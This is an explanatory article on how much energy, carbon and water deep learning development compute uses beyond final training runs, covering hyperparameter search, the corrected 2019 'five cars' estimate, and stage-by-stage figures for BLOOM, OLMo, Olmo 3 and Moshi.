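# The energy cost of hyperparameter search and repeated experiments in deep learning

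## Training runs, experiments and how their energy is counted

A deep learning model consists of a network design and a very large set of numbers, its weights. A computer finds the weights by working through example data and adjusting them a little at each step. A training run is one execution of this procedure with every setting fixed in advance. Researchers carry out many training runs to produce a released model. They test ideas on small versions, try out settings, track down bugs and discard failures before the final run, which is the run or chain of runs that produces the model they release.

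Published energy figures usually cover only the final training run. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found that the environmental figures developers had published for their language models, including Meta's for Llama and Google's for Gemma, covered only the final runs of released models. All other computing on a model is called development compute. In the project Morrison and colleagues measured themselves, the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 language models, development took more than four fifths of the time on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in training.

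### What the runs are for

Training adjusts a model's weights, but researchers have to choose its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the batch size (how many examples the model processes per step) and the width of the network. Theory seldom gives the best values for a new design, so researchers look for them by hyperparameter search. They train the model repeatedly with different settings, chosen from a regular grid, at random or by a more sophisticated method, and keep the settings that work best.

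A run's random seed is the number that fixes its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing the seed shifts the result somewhat even when the hyperparameters stay the same. A small gain from one run to the next may be luck, so a careful team repeats runs with several seeds to find out. In an ablation, the team removes or alters one component and trains again to measure what that component contributed. Much of this work can use a proxy model, a smaller or more briefly trained version that helps predict what will work at full size.

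*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) traces an industrial project from start to finish, using the logs of 3,534 training runs behind Moshi, a spoken-dialogue model from the French laboratory Kyutai. The project began with exploration, in which the researchers tried alternative designs in many moderately sized runs. Design work and hyperparameter search followed. Alongside this work there were many short debugging runs, as well as failed runs that performed too badly to be useful even for choosing settings. The final runs came next, followed by most of the ablations, which the team needed for its paper and for checking its design choices.

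Some of these experiments need little computation however large the final model becomes. For example, a bug in the code that loads the data will often show up on a very small network. Others have to run at or near full scale because the answer changes with size, so the computation they need grows with the final run. A test that takes 1% of a final run needs ten times as much computation once the final run has grown tenfold. The first and longest stage of training for the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, took about 1.05 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor in use for one hour). A trial of 1% of that length would have taken about 10,500 GPU-hours, slightly more than the final preference tuning and reinforcement learning of the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model combined.

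*Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) cited an estimate that the compute used to train leading models rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. As final runs grow, experiments at their scale need more compute too. Developers can experiment on smaller proxy models instead where earlier work has established how results on small models carry over to large ones. Such work exists for ordinary language models, but there was much less of it for speech-to-speech models when Kyutai built Moshi. López-Rauhut and colleagues give this as one reason why so much of the project's experimentation took place at scale.

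### From a count of experiments to a sum over runs

Schwartz and colleagues proposed a compact relation for the cost of a machine learning result R:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

E is the energy used to process one example, D is the size of the training dataset and H is the number of hyperparameter experiments. Total energy use is directly proportional to each of the three, so halving the number of experiments saves as much as halving the energy used per example. Most efficiency research at the time focused on E alone. H could be very large. One DeepMind study evaluated 1,500 hyperparameter settings for a single fixed architecture. Readers also knew less about H than about the other two factors, because researchers often left the number of experiments out of their papers.

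The relation is a simplification, as Schwartz and colleagues acknowledged. A hyperparameter such as width changes E itself, and the number of passes over the data does not appear. For energy accounting the bigger trouble is that H multiplies one common price, as if all experiments cost the same. The exact version is a sum over runs:

C = g₁t₁ + g₂t₂ + … + gₙtₙ

Here run i uses gᵢ GPUs for tᵢ hours, and C is measured in GPU-hours. A run on 8 GPUs for 10 hours adds 80 GPU-hours to C.

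The Moshi logs show that the number of runs can be a poor guide to the compute they use. By López-Rauhut and colleagues' figures, the 3,534 runs took about 2.8 million GPU-hours in total. The final pretraining run of the main model took about 45,000, and multiplying that by the number of runs would give nearly 160 million. Most runs were small, and 13% of them accounted for 89% of the compute. The 1,472 failed runs together used around a tenth of the compute, as did the 80 ablation runs, so an average ablation used roughly twenty times as much as an average failed run.

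### The development multiplier

Dividing a project's total compute by the compute of its final runs gives the development multiplier, M. Many sources give the development share instead: the fraction s of the total that went to everything except the final runs. The two are easy to convert:

M = 1 / (1 − s)

A share of 50% means a multiplier M of 2, and 80% means 5. M rises faster at high shares, from 10 at 90% to 25 at 96%, so a few percentage points of uncertainty there make a large difference.

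The same change can also look different in the two measures. The development share rose from around 50% for an earlier set of models from the Allen Institute to 82.2% for Olmo 3, which Morrison and colleagues describe as an increase of roughly 65%, while the multiplier rose from 2 to 5.6. Morrison and colleagues ask developers to disclose, at the least, that development used N times as many resources as final training. This N can be confused with the multiplier M, but it leaves the final runs out of the numerator, so it equals M − 1, or 4.6 for Olmo 3.

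The multiplier also depends slightly on the unit. Measured in GPU electricity, the Olmo 3 development share is 80.9% and the multiplier is 5.2, because development runs drew somewhat less power per GPU than final runs. Neither figure includes the team's use of other models to generate synthetic training data, which took about 4.9 million hours on AMD processors. These processors drew around 200 watts each, a third of what the training cluster's Nvidia H100 processors drew under similar work, so a combined total of hours would have no clear meaning.

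### From GPU-hours to electricity, carbon and water

A GPU-hour is a measure of time, and several factors stand between it and a quantity of electricity:

energy = GPU-hours × power per GPU × overhead for other equipment × PUE

With the Olmo 3 parameters, each GPU draws about 600 watts, so 1,000 GPU-hours use 600 kilowatt-hours (kWh). Including the processors, memory, fans and network equipment around the GPUs multiplies this by 1.74, to 1,044 kWh. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the electricity a data center draws divided by what its computers draw. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and power losses add a fifth, which brings the total to 1,253 kWh. At a grid carbon intensity of 0.332 kg of CO2 equivalent per kWh, the emissions are 416 kg.

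Water use is also calculated from energy use. The Olmo 3 data center cools its machines in a closed loop and evaporates no water on site, but the power plants that supply it consume 1.29 liters per kWh, or about 1,600 liters for this example.

Moshi's developers used the same type of GPU in Paris, and the parameters in the study by López-Rauhut and colleagues give rather different results.

| For 1,000 GPU-hours on H100 processors | Olmo 3, Texas | Moshi, Paris |
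|---|---|---|
| GPUs alone | 600 kWh | 665 kWh |
| With other computing equipment | 1,044 kWh | 1,284 kWh |
| With cooling and power losses | 1,253 kWh | 1,604 kWh |
| Emissions from electricity | 416 kg | 66 kg |
| Water | about 1,600 liters | about 5,700 liters |
| Emissions from making the hardware | 13 kg | 32 kg |

Power per GPU is the factor that varies most between kinds of run. In the Olmo 3 project, Morrison and colleagues measured 620 to 649 watts during pretraining but only 272 to 361 watts during preference tuning. Reinforcement learning used two groups of GPUs. One generated the model's practice answers at around 600 watts. The other updated the weights at 130 to 220 watts, because it spent about three quarters of its time waiting for answers. Assuming 600 watts for every GPU would overstate the second group's electricity use by a factor of at least 2.7.

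When power isn't measured, developers often assume that the chip draws its full rated power, as Meta did for its Llama models. Uptime Institute (2025), a data center advisory organization, estimated that average utilization is closer to 70% than 100% even in training, so this assumption overestimates energy use. The error can be modest for pretraining, since the Olmo 3 readings were about 90% of the H100's rated 700 watts.

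The factor of 1.74 is a rough estimate. The research group Epoch AI calculated it by multiplying 1.53 for the rest of the server by 1.14 for other computing equipment. Both numbers derive from Nvidia's specifications and reference design for a newer system, the GB200, at peak operation, not from measurements of the H100 machines that trained Olmo 3. A ratio taken at peak is also less accurate when GPUs are half idle, because the power used by fans and memory does not fall in proportion. López-Rauhut and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming a constant power draw for most of the other equipment, and they arrived at a larger overhead.

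PUE matters less but is often missing. Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue (2023), in *How to Estimate Carbon Footprint When Training Deep Learning Models?*, advise using the 2022 average of 1.55 when the true value is unknown. This would raise the energy estimate in the Olmo 3 example by 29%.

Carbon intensity has the widest range of all. López-Rauhut and colleagues estimate that the electricity for Moshi caused 213 tonnes of emissions in France and would have caused 3,200 tonnes in Poland. Their estimate of water consumption is lower for Poland, because its coal and gas plants consume less water per kWh than France's nuclear and hydroelectric plants. Carbon intensity also varies from day to day. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues list 64 grams per kWh for France on 5 March 2023 and 137 on 29 March.

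Emissions in tonnes depend on PUE and the carbon intensity of the electricity, so they are a poor guide to how many experiments a team ran. The multiplier is more reliable because both factors apply equally to development and final runs and cancel out, provided that all the runs took place in one data center on a similar electricity mix.

### Emissions from making the hardware

Mining, chip fabrication and transport cause emissions before a GPU is used. Analysts spread these embodied emissions over the hours they expect the hardware to be in use, then assign each project a share based on the hours it used. López-Rauhut and colleagues assume a life of four years with the equipment busy 60% of the time, or about 21,000 hours. They estimate that making one GPU emits 270 kg of CO2 equivalent, or 0.013 kg per GPU-hour. Morrison and colleagues use the same hourly figure for Olmo 3.

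The Moshi figure in the table is more than twice as high because it also includes memory modules, power supplies and the rest of the server. The 32 memory modules in a server account for almost as much of the figure as its eight GPUs. Embodied emissions make up about a third of total emissions for Moshi, which used the low-carbon French grid, and about 4% for Olmo 3, which used a more carbon-intensive grid and whose estimate covers less of the hardware.

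These numbers are rough, both because GPU manufacturers do not disclose the footprint of their products and because the results depend heavily on assumptions about use. Keeping the hardware for six years would cut embodied emissions by a third, while using it only 40% of the time would raise them by half. Embodied emissions are counted by GPU-hours rather than electricity, so a GPU that is idle for most of a run adds as much to the total as one that is fully used throughout.

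### What measuring software records

Researchers who want their own figures can add a tracker to their code, such as CodeCarbon, a popular open-source library. According to CodeCarbon's *Methodology*, it samples power every 15 seconds by default, taking GPU readings from the device and processor readings from hardware counters where the machine allows it. It estimates memory power from the amount installed. It does not count disks, network traffic or cooling, and it assumes a PUE of 1.0, meaning no overhead, unless the user enters a value.

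Missing data can distort the result without any sign in the output. If the software cannot read the GPU's sensor, it leaves out the GPU. If it cannot determine the machine's location, it assumes world average emissions of 475 grams per kWh, which would overstate emissions in France more than elevenfold.

The tools' readings tend to be lower than those of physical power meters. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues ran seven tools on two image-processing tasks, and CodeCarbon came closest, at 80% to 102% of the meter reading. Its better results came mostly from a task that lasted about a minute, too short for some of the meters to take more than one reading. On the other task, which ran for an hour or more, its readings were 80% to 95% of the meter reading.

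In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) filmed a plug-in energy meter while 50 vision and language models ran on a workstation. CodeCarbon's estimates were always too low, with errors of up to 40%. Fischer tested trained models in use on a single machine, not training, so the figure may not apply to training on a cluster. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026) cites a test by Kocher and colleagues that put the usual shortfall at about 20%. López-Rauhut and colleagues call tools of this kind accurate, which seems generous for absolute figures. The shortfall matters less for a multiplier, as long as it is similar for large and small runs.

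None of the seven tools counted embodied emissions or the electricity that machines use between runs, which can be substantial. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues left an eight-GPU server idle for as long as one of their training jobs had taken, and it used 73% as much electricity as during the job. The job had kept the GPUs only about 14% busy, so the ratio would be lower for training that kept them busier. Still, when a team reserves machines while it decides what to try next, those machines use electricity that doesn't appear in any run log.

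A tracker also has to be in place before the experiments start. Kyutai had recorded how long its runs lasted and how many GPUs they used, but not how much power they drew, so López-Rauhut and colleagues assumed 95% GPU utilization throughout, based on what the lab's researchers told them. If the true average were 70%, their estimates would fall by 15% for primary energy and 10% for emissions. Counting only the final runs would have missed more than 96% of the compute.

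## The 2019 estimates of search emissions and their correction

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), three researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, made one of the first attempts to quantify the emissions from AI training. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, they estimated the energy use of several natural language processing (NLP) models, and in two cases they compared a single training run with a whole program of experiments. The press reported one of these comparisons as the claim that training an AI model emits as much carbon as five cars. Two years later, researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, showed that this figure was far too high.

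### Power readings and published training times

Strubell and colleagues trained each model for at most a day, usually on one GPU, and repeatedly measured the power drawn by the GPU, the processor and the memory. They took the full training time and the number of GPUs from the papers that introduced the models. They multiplied the total power by the training time and by a PUE of 1.58, the average for data centers in 2018. To get emissions, they multiplied the energy by 0.954 pounds of CO2 per kWh, the average for US electricity.

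The Transformer, a translation model that Google published in 2017, is the basis of today's language models. Google trained the large version on eight P100 GPUs for 84 hours. At an estimated total power draw of 1,515 watts, this came to 201 kWh and 192 pounds (87 kg) of CO2.

| | One training run | With experiments or search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP pipeline | 39 lb | 78,468 lb | about 2,010 |
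| Large Transformer | 192 lb | 626,155 lb | about 3,260 |

The two similar ratios have very different origins. The researchers had their own project's records for the NLP pipeline, but they had to reconstruct the Transformer search from another team's paper.

### A project log of 4,789 jobs

The pipeline was Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention, a model that labels parts of speech, grammatical structure and the roles words play in a sentence. Strubell, McCallum and other colleagues published it in 2018 and won a best paper award at a leading NLP conference. For the case study, Strubell and colleagues went through the logs of all the training done to develop the model.

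The work took 172 days, during which the team ran 123 small grid searches over hyperparameters, which produced 4,789 jobs. The shortest jobs lasted three minutes, a sign that they had crashed, and the longest lasted nine days. Together, the jobs used 9,998 days of GPU time, or 27 years, equivalent to nearly 60 GPUs running continuously throughout that period. The electricity would have cost about $9,870 at average US prices, and renting the GPUs from a cloud provider would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000.

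A single training run of the model took 120 GPU-hours, but the average job in the log took only about 50, so the 4,789 jobs used about 2,000 times as much compute as one run. Most of this compute went into research that later users of the model would not have to repeat. Strubell and colleagues estimated that tuning the finished model for a new dataset would take 24 jobs, or 2,880 GPU-hours, about 1% of the project's total.

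The ratio of 2,010 is a development multiplier only if one run counts as the final run. If the published results had needed 20 trained models, for example, the multiplier would be about 100.

### Reconstructing Google's search

The larger figure was for a neural architecture search, an automated search over network designs. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes the search, which started from the Transformer and changed parts of its design at random. The program trained each variant, kept the better ones and repeated the process on those. It tried 15,000 designs and stopped training most of them early. The search took 979 million training steps in total and produced a more efficient network, the Evolved Transformer.

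Strubell and colleagues converted these steps into energy using the training speed of the large Transformer, which had taken 84 hours on eight P100 GPUs to run 300,000 steps. At that speed, 979 million steps would take 274,120 hours on the same eight GPUs, or about 2.2 million GPU-hours. Using the same power, PUE and grid average as before, they estimated 656 megawatt-hours (MWh) and 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2.

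This calculation treated every step of the search as a step of the large Transformer. The ratio of about 3,260 was 979 million steps divided by 300,000. It could be right only if the average step in the search had used as much energy as a step in the full-size run.

The researchers also calculated how long the search would have taken on Google's own chips, TPUs. This time they used the speed of the smaller, "base" Transformer and got 32,623 hours on a single chip, which was almost exactly right. But Google had not published the power draw of its TPUs, so they could not convert these hours into emissions, and the widely quoted figure came from the GPU calculation.

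*Energy and Policy Considerations for Modern Deep Learning Research* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2020) updated the estimates, halving the figure for emissions per kWh because Amazon's cloud service now reported 50% renewable energy. This lowered the estimates to 313,078 pounds for the search and 96 pounds for the single run, leaving the ratio between them unchanged. The update did not correct the mistake about the size of the models in the search.

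### Five cars

The 2019 paper opened with a table comparing its estimates with familiar sources of emissions. The table put the lifetime emissions of an average American car, including fuel, at 126,000 pounds, about a fifth of the figure for the search. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tweet of the table by one of the 2019 paper's authors spread widely on social media, and that news outlets then took up the story. Strubell is a co-author of both papers.

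In June 2019 MIT Technology Review reported that training could emit nearly five times as much carbon as an average American car in its lifetime, and its headline attributed this to training a single AI model. The article explained that the emissions came from architecture search, and it described the log of 4,789 jobs. It put the emissions of BERT, the highest-emitting model without such a search, at about 1,400 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent. The lowest figure in the 2019 paper for training a model was 26 pounds. Readers who saw only the headline could not tell that the five-car figure covered a search through thousands of designs, or that it was an estimate for hardware Google had not used.

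Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) found, in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, that some research papers also took the 2019 search estimate of 284 tonnes as the emissions from training the Evolved Transformer once. One run took 120 TPU-hours, cost about $40 and, by their estimate, emitted 2.4 kg, about 120,000 times less. The 2.4 kg figure allows for clean energy that Google bought for its Iowa data center. Without this allowance, a run emitted about 14 kg, or roughly 20,000 times less than the search estimate.

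Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy consumption in April 2025, and 9% of them still repeated the claim that training a language model emits as much as five cars. By then that figure was too low for many large models. Google had reported emissions of about 1,248 tonnes for its Gemma models and Meta 11,390 tonnes for Llama 3, respectively more than 4 and 40 times the 2019 estimate for the search.

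### The correction step by step

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) recalculated the search's emissions from Google's internal records. The team included all three researchers who wrote the Evolved Transformer paper, so it knew what had run and where.

The largest part of the correction concerned the models in the search. The search by So and colleagues used the base Transformer, which needs 2.3 times less computation per step than the large one. They also trained each candidate on one chip with a batch of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the 2019 estimate assumed eight chips and a batch of 32,768. This reduced the computation per step by another factor of 8. Together, the two differences lower the estimate by a factor of about 18.7, from 284 tonnes to 15.2.

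The rest of the correction replaced the assumed GPUs and average American data center with the TPUs and Georgia data center that Google had used. The search took 32,633 hours on TPUs, compared with an estimated 117,780 on P100 GPUs. Each TPU drew slightly more power, 208 watts against an assumed 189 for the GPU, so the change in hardware cut energy use by a factor of 3.3. The data center's PUE was 1.10 instead of 1.58, which cut it by a further factor of 1.4. Carbon intensity made almost no difference because Georgia's electricity was close to the US average.

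| Change to the estimate | Reduced by a factor of | Emissions after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | – | 284 tonnes |
| Base model instead of large model | 2.3 | 122 tonnes |
| Batch one eighth as large | 8 | 15.2 tonnes |
| TPUs instead of P100 GPUs | 3.3 | 4.6 tonnes |
| PUE of 1.10 instead of 1.58 | 1.4 | 3.2 tonnes |

The corrected estimate was 3.2 tonnes of emissions and 7.5 MWh of energy, 88 times lower than the original. Only the factor of 18.7 in this difference corrects an error about what the search involved. Strubell and colleagues had no access to Google's energy data, so they used averages, which were a reasonable substitute. A university that repeated the search on P100 GPUs in an average data center would still have emitted around 15 tonnes.

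The error about the models' size was easy to make. David So and colleagues wrote that they could not find a proxy task that needed less compute, though they had tried using less data and stopping runs very early, and that they had searched directly on a demanding translation dataset. The models in the search were small, but the details were scattered over several parts of the paper, as Patterson and colleagues acknowledged.

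Some of the 2019 figures were instead too low. Patterson and colleagues measured 296 watts per P100 GPU for the large Transformer, including the surrounding equipment, while the 2019 estimate used 189 watts. A single run in an average data center therefore took about 316 kWh instead of 201 kWh.

The correction also lowers the ratio between the search and a single run. Training the Evolved Transformer once on TPUs took about 30 kWh, so the search used roughly 250 times as much energy. Patterson and colleagues gave a ratio of 1,347 in their 2022 paper, but they compared emissions from the search in Georgia with emissions calculated for a single run in Iowa after deducting clean energy purchases. Energy is the better basis for comparison here because it doesn't depend on how the electricity was generated.

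The corrected figure covers only the main search. To test their method, So and colleagues also ran six versions of the search three times each, with up to 446 million steps per run. These trials took as many as 8 billion steps in total, eight times the number in the main search. At the same energy per step, they would have used around 60 MWh. Together, all the searches in the paper would have used about a tenth of the energy that the 2019 estimate gave for a single search.

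### Whether a search pays for itself

Patterson and colleagues objected to attributing the search's emissions to any single model. They argued that developers run such a search once for a type of problem and a set of possible designs, and can then train the resulting network many times. They compared it to using a supercomputer to design an efficient LED bulb, where nobody would add the energy of the whole simulation to the footprint of every bulb.

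Their main example was Meena, a Google chatbot built on the Evolved Transformer. Training it used 232 MWh and emitted 96 tonnes. They estimated that an ordinary Transformer would have emitted 48.5 tonnes more, 15 times the emissions of the main search. This implies that the Evolved Transformer used about a third less energy, a larger saving than the 25% they had found in translation at the same accuracy. A 25% saving on Meena would be about 32 tonnes, still ten times the search's emissions.

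Whether the search saves energy overall depends largely on the size of the models that reuse the design. A translation run used about 40 kWh with the large Transformer and 30 kWh with the Evolved Transformer. At a saving of 10 kWh per run, it would take 750 runs to recover the 7.5 MWh spent on the search. With a saving of 25%, the search breaks even once the new network has replaced training that would have used 30 MWh, so one large model can be enough. Patterson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that architecture search is a net gain if developers train the resulting model "more than a few times", but this is too optimistic for small models.

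Including the 60 MWh of additional searches also reduces the net saving. A 25% saving on Meena amounts to about 77 MWh, only slightly more than all the searches used together. That saving is uncertain too, because So and colleagues found that the new design's advantage in translation quality shrank as models grew, and Meena was more than ten times the size of the largest model they had tested.

A search saves no energy if nobody reuses its result, and reuse may not last long. By 2021 another search at Google, which took 6.2 MWh, had found Primer, a network 4.2 times as fast as the original Transformer, compared with about 1.3 times for the Evolved Transformer. Patterson and colleagues pointed out that developers had made more than 4,000 copies of the code for some other networks found by search, but this count does not show how often anyone trained the models or how large the runs were.

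### The case study after the correction

Patterson and colleagues did not revise the case study of the NLP pipeline. Its figure of 27 years of GPU time came from the project's own log, not guesses about another team's work. The conversion to 78,468 pounds of CO2 used average values for cooling and the grid, but these largely cancel out in the ratio of about 2,000 to one.

That ratio does not carry over to large models. One run of the pipeline cost about $5 in electricity, so its developers could afford thousands of jobs. Patterson and colleagues noted that a large language model can take a month to train and that developers cannot repeat such a run many times. They expected teams to explore with smaller tasks instead, and cited a Google project in which exploration used about as much compute as the final training, a development multiplier of about 2. They also doubted that outsiders could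 ever verify claims about preliminary runs.

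## Where compute went in openly documented projects

Since 2022, several developers of open models have published figures for their preliminary runs as well as their final ones, and one laboratory has given outside researchers its detailed logs. The development multipliers range from 1.5 to about 27, both because some teams experimented far more than others and because teams differed in what they counted as part of the project.

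### BLOOM and its trial models

BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion weights, came out of BigScience, a project that involved more than a thousand researchers between May 2021 and May 2022. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, added up everything that BigScience members ran on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The total was 3.46 million GPU-hours and 1,163 MWh. The final run took 1.08 million GPU-hours and 433 MWh of this, so the development multiplier is 3.2 in GPU-hours and 2.7 in electricity.

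The two figures differ because the experiments ran mostly on older chips. The final run used Nvidia's A100, which is rated at 400 watts. More than 90% of the other GPU-hours were on the V100, for which the totals imply about 300 watts.

Luccioni and colleagues calculated electricity use from the rated power of the GPUs alone. When they measured the A100 machines during training, running the code used only about 54% of the power that the machines, their network and their cooling drew. If the V100 machines had a similar overhead, the project used nearly twice as much electricity as they calculated, though the multiplier would hardly change.

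The researchers published an emissions total of 124 tonnes, but their component figures add up to about 140. The GPUs' electricity caused about 66 tonnes, and making the hardware and keeping it switched on caused another 73. The researchers appear to have added the 73 tonnes to their 50.5-tonne estimate for the final model alone.

A trial model with 104 billion weights used 267 MWh, more than a third of all development energy and over 60% as much as the final run. Work on models with about 1 billion weights used 159 MWh, nearly twice as much as work on a model with 13 billion weights. Evaluation used 43 MWh, and tasks such as data processing and benchmarking used 58 MWh.

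BigScience also released some of the smaller models, including one from the 1-billion group, so part of this training produced finished models as well as information. Counting all of that group's energy as final training would lower the multiplier from 2.7 to 2.0.

OPT is a Meta model of almost the same size as BLOOM. Its developers wrote that experiments, baselines and ablations made their total footprint roughly 2 times higher. This can mean either twice or three times the final run, and readers have taken it in different ways. BLOOM's total was 2.7 times its final run, between the two. Luccioni and colleagues describe BLOOM's development overhead as slightly higher than OPT's, while *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, describes it as slightly lower.

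### The early OLMo models and the disputed 50%

A similar ambiguity affects the most widely cited figure for development compute. It comes from the Allen Institute for AI, whose OLMo models preceded Olmo 3. In *OLMo* (2024), its first report on the series, the institute estimated that pretraining its models with 7 billion weights used 239 MWh. It called this estimate a lower bound because it excluded debugging, hyperparameter tuning and downtime.

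*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports the energy used for development runs as well as final training, for models with 20 million to 13 billion weights. The 813 development runs were used to make training more stable, compare ways of setting the starting weights, and choose hyperparameters and data mixtures. They took 680,000 GPU-hours and 459 MWh, and work on the models with 7 and 13 billion weights accounted for about 70% of this use. Training the full series took 913 MWh. Both energy figures are based on measured GPU power and exclude the rest of the server.

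According to the abstract, development amounted to "∼50% of that of training". Development used 459 MWh and training used 913 MWh, so development accounted for a third of the 1,372 MWh total. The total was about 1.5 times the energy used for training alone.

Later papers disagree about this result. López-Rauhut and colleagues correctly report that final training accounted for two thirds of the project's impact. Morrison and colleagues' 2026 paper on Olmo 3 misstates the finding, putting development at about 50% of total compute and at one point describing it as roughly equal to the final runs, even though two of its three authors had also worked on the original paper. Based on the published energy totals, the multiplier rose from 1.5 for the early models to 5.2 for Olmo 3, a steeper rise than the 50% figure implies.

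A development share close to half is defensible only with different accounting boundaries. The 913 MWh includes 84 MWh for six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting that energy as development raises the share from 33% to 40%.

The GPU-hours in the study also can't cover every model in the energy total. Development accounts for 41% of the 1.65 million GPU-hours, which leaves 970,000 for full training. Spreading 913 MWh over those hours gives about 940 watts per GPU, but an H100 draws at most 700 watts, or 840 with an allowance of a fifth for cooling. One of the original 7-billion-parameter models ran on a different supercomputer, LUMI, and the emissions given for its twin imply that it ran in another data center as well. Without these two models, and with the unreleased ones counted as development, development's share comes to 49%.

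Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, describes how it built the small language model SmolLM3 in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). According to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a commentary on the playbook, ablations and debugging took more than 160,000 GPU-hours, over half as many as the final run. This implies that the project used at least 1.5 times the compute of the final run, counting only those two kinds of experiment.

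### Olmo 3 by stage

For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million GPU-hours on the institute's cluster in Texas, of which 6.85 million went to development. Development used about 8.3 gigawatt-hours (GWh) and the final runs 1.9 GWh. Generating synthetic training data on another supercomputer took 2.0 GWh. The total was about 12.3 GWh, and emissions were 4,251 tonnes, including 172 tonnes from making the hardware.

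The final runs produced models in two sizes, with 7 and 32 billion weights. Each size has an "Instruct" version that answers directly and a "Think" version that reasons at length first. Training went through several stages:

- In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens.
- Mid-training continues this on a much smaller set of selected data, and a further step teaches the model to handle long documents.
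- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers.
- Preference optimization uses pairs of answers, one better than the other.
- In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training rewards the correct attempts.

| Stage | GPU-hours, all runs | GPU-hours, final runs | Development share | Part of all development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
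| Pretraining | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 68.5% | 41% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 97.5% | 35% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300,000 | 21,000 | 92.9% | 4% |
| Preference optimization | 67,000 | 2,000 | 97.1% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413,000 | 115,000 | 91.8% | 19% |
| All stages | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 82.2% | 100% |

A stage can have a high development share but use little compute. In preference optimization, the team used more than 30 times as much compute to try out candidates as it did for the final runs, but those final runs were so short that all the experiments at this stage made up only 1% of development compute. Pretraining has the lowest development share because its final runs were very large, yet it accounts for more development compute than any other stage.

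Mid-training stands out for both the amount and the share of its compute that went to experiments. The team used 2.4 million GPU-hours to test which data to include, in what proportions and in what order, and 62,000 for the final runs, so experiments made up 97.5% of the total. Some of the data-mixing experiments may also have helped with pretraining, in which case that figure overstates the share for mid-training alone.

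Reinforcement learning accounts for 8% of the compute in the final runs but 17% of the project's total. Each experiment uses a lot of compute because the model has to generate new practice answers as it learns, and the Think models' answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens. In the final runs of the larger Think model, the stages it did not share with the Instruct version used 98 MWh, 17 times as much as the Instruct version's own stages. Generating answers accounted for 87% of the 98 MWh. Development's share was similar for the GPUs that generate answers (91.3%) and those that update the weights (92.9%).

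Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise in the development share to the number of training stages. Every stage has its own hyperparameters, data and design choices. Finding a good learning rate for pretraining, for example, doesn't help a team decide which answers to reward in reinforcement learning. The researchers estimate that a project with only pretraining has one major cycle of experiments, while Olmo 3 had at least six. Most of the added stages have short final runs, so they add far more compute to development than to the final runs. Stages after pretraining used 14% of the compute for final runs but 59% of the compute for development.

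The figures for each stage suggest that new kinds of training explain only part of the rise. Olmo 3's pretraining alone has a multiplier of 3.2 in GPU-hours, compared with 1.7 for the whole of the earlier project. Adding mid-training, which the earlier project had also experimented with, raises Olmo 3's multiplier to 4.9, and adding all the later stages raises it only to 5.6. Most of the increase therefore came from heavier experimentation in kinds of training that the institute had worked on before.

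### Moshi and its few large runs

Kyutai developed Moshi, its spoken-dialogue model, over nine months. The main model, which processes speech and has 7 billion weights, starts from the weights of a text model called Helium. The project also includes a tokenizer that converts sound to tokens and back, and a data generator that produces synthetic conversations for training. The 3,534 logged runs cover everything except Helium, for which Kyutai provided only the total compute and the compute for the final run.

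The project took 3.26 million GPU-hours in total. López-Rauhut and colleagues estimate that it used about 5 GWh of electricity and caused 319 tonnes of emissions, including those from making the hardware. They left out data collection, processing and storage because they had too little information.

| Purpose of the runs | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Design and hyperparameter tuning | 71% |
| Ablations and safety analyses | 11% |
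| Failed runs | 10% |
| Debugging | 3.9% |
| Final runs | under 4% |

Debugging took about as much compute as training the final models, and the ablations and safety analyses took roughly three times as much. About 10% of the compute went to checking models during training runs, including nearly 2% of the total for generating speech samples for people to judge.

In Kyutai's logs, excluding Helium, 13% of runs used 89% of the compute, and most of these took more than about one GPU-month (730 GPU-hours). The remaining 3,000 or so runs averaged around 100 GPU-hours each. Skipping half of them would have saved only 5% or 6% of the compute. Runs under one GPU-day made up 42% of all runs but used a negligible part of the compute.

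At the other extreme, 19 runs took more than three GPU-years each and accounted for 30% of the compute. They averaged about 44,000 GPU-hours, almost exactly as much as the main model's final pretraining run. Avoiding one of them would have saved as much compute as avoiding more than 400 of the smaller runs. Only 4 of the 1,472 failed runs took more than a GPU-year, compared with 13 of the 80 ablation runs.

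The largest runs were all in pretraining. Runs of more than five GPU-years made up 43% of the compute for pretraining the main model. In fine-tuning, the last stage, no run took more than a GPU-month, and the whole stage used less than 1% of the project's compute. A team that wants to reduce its energy use would therefore do best to look first at its long pretraining experiments. Small runs can also save energy, because a short test may reveal a bug before a long run begins.

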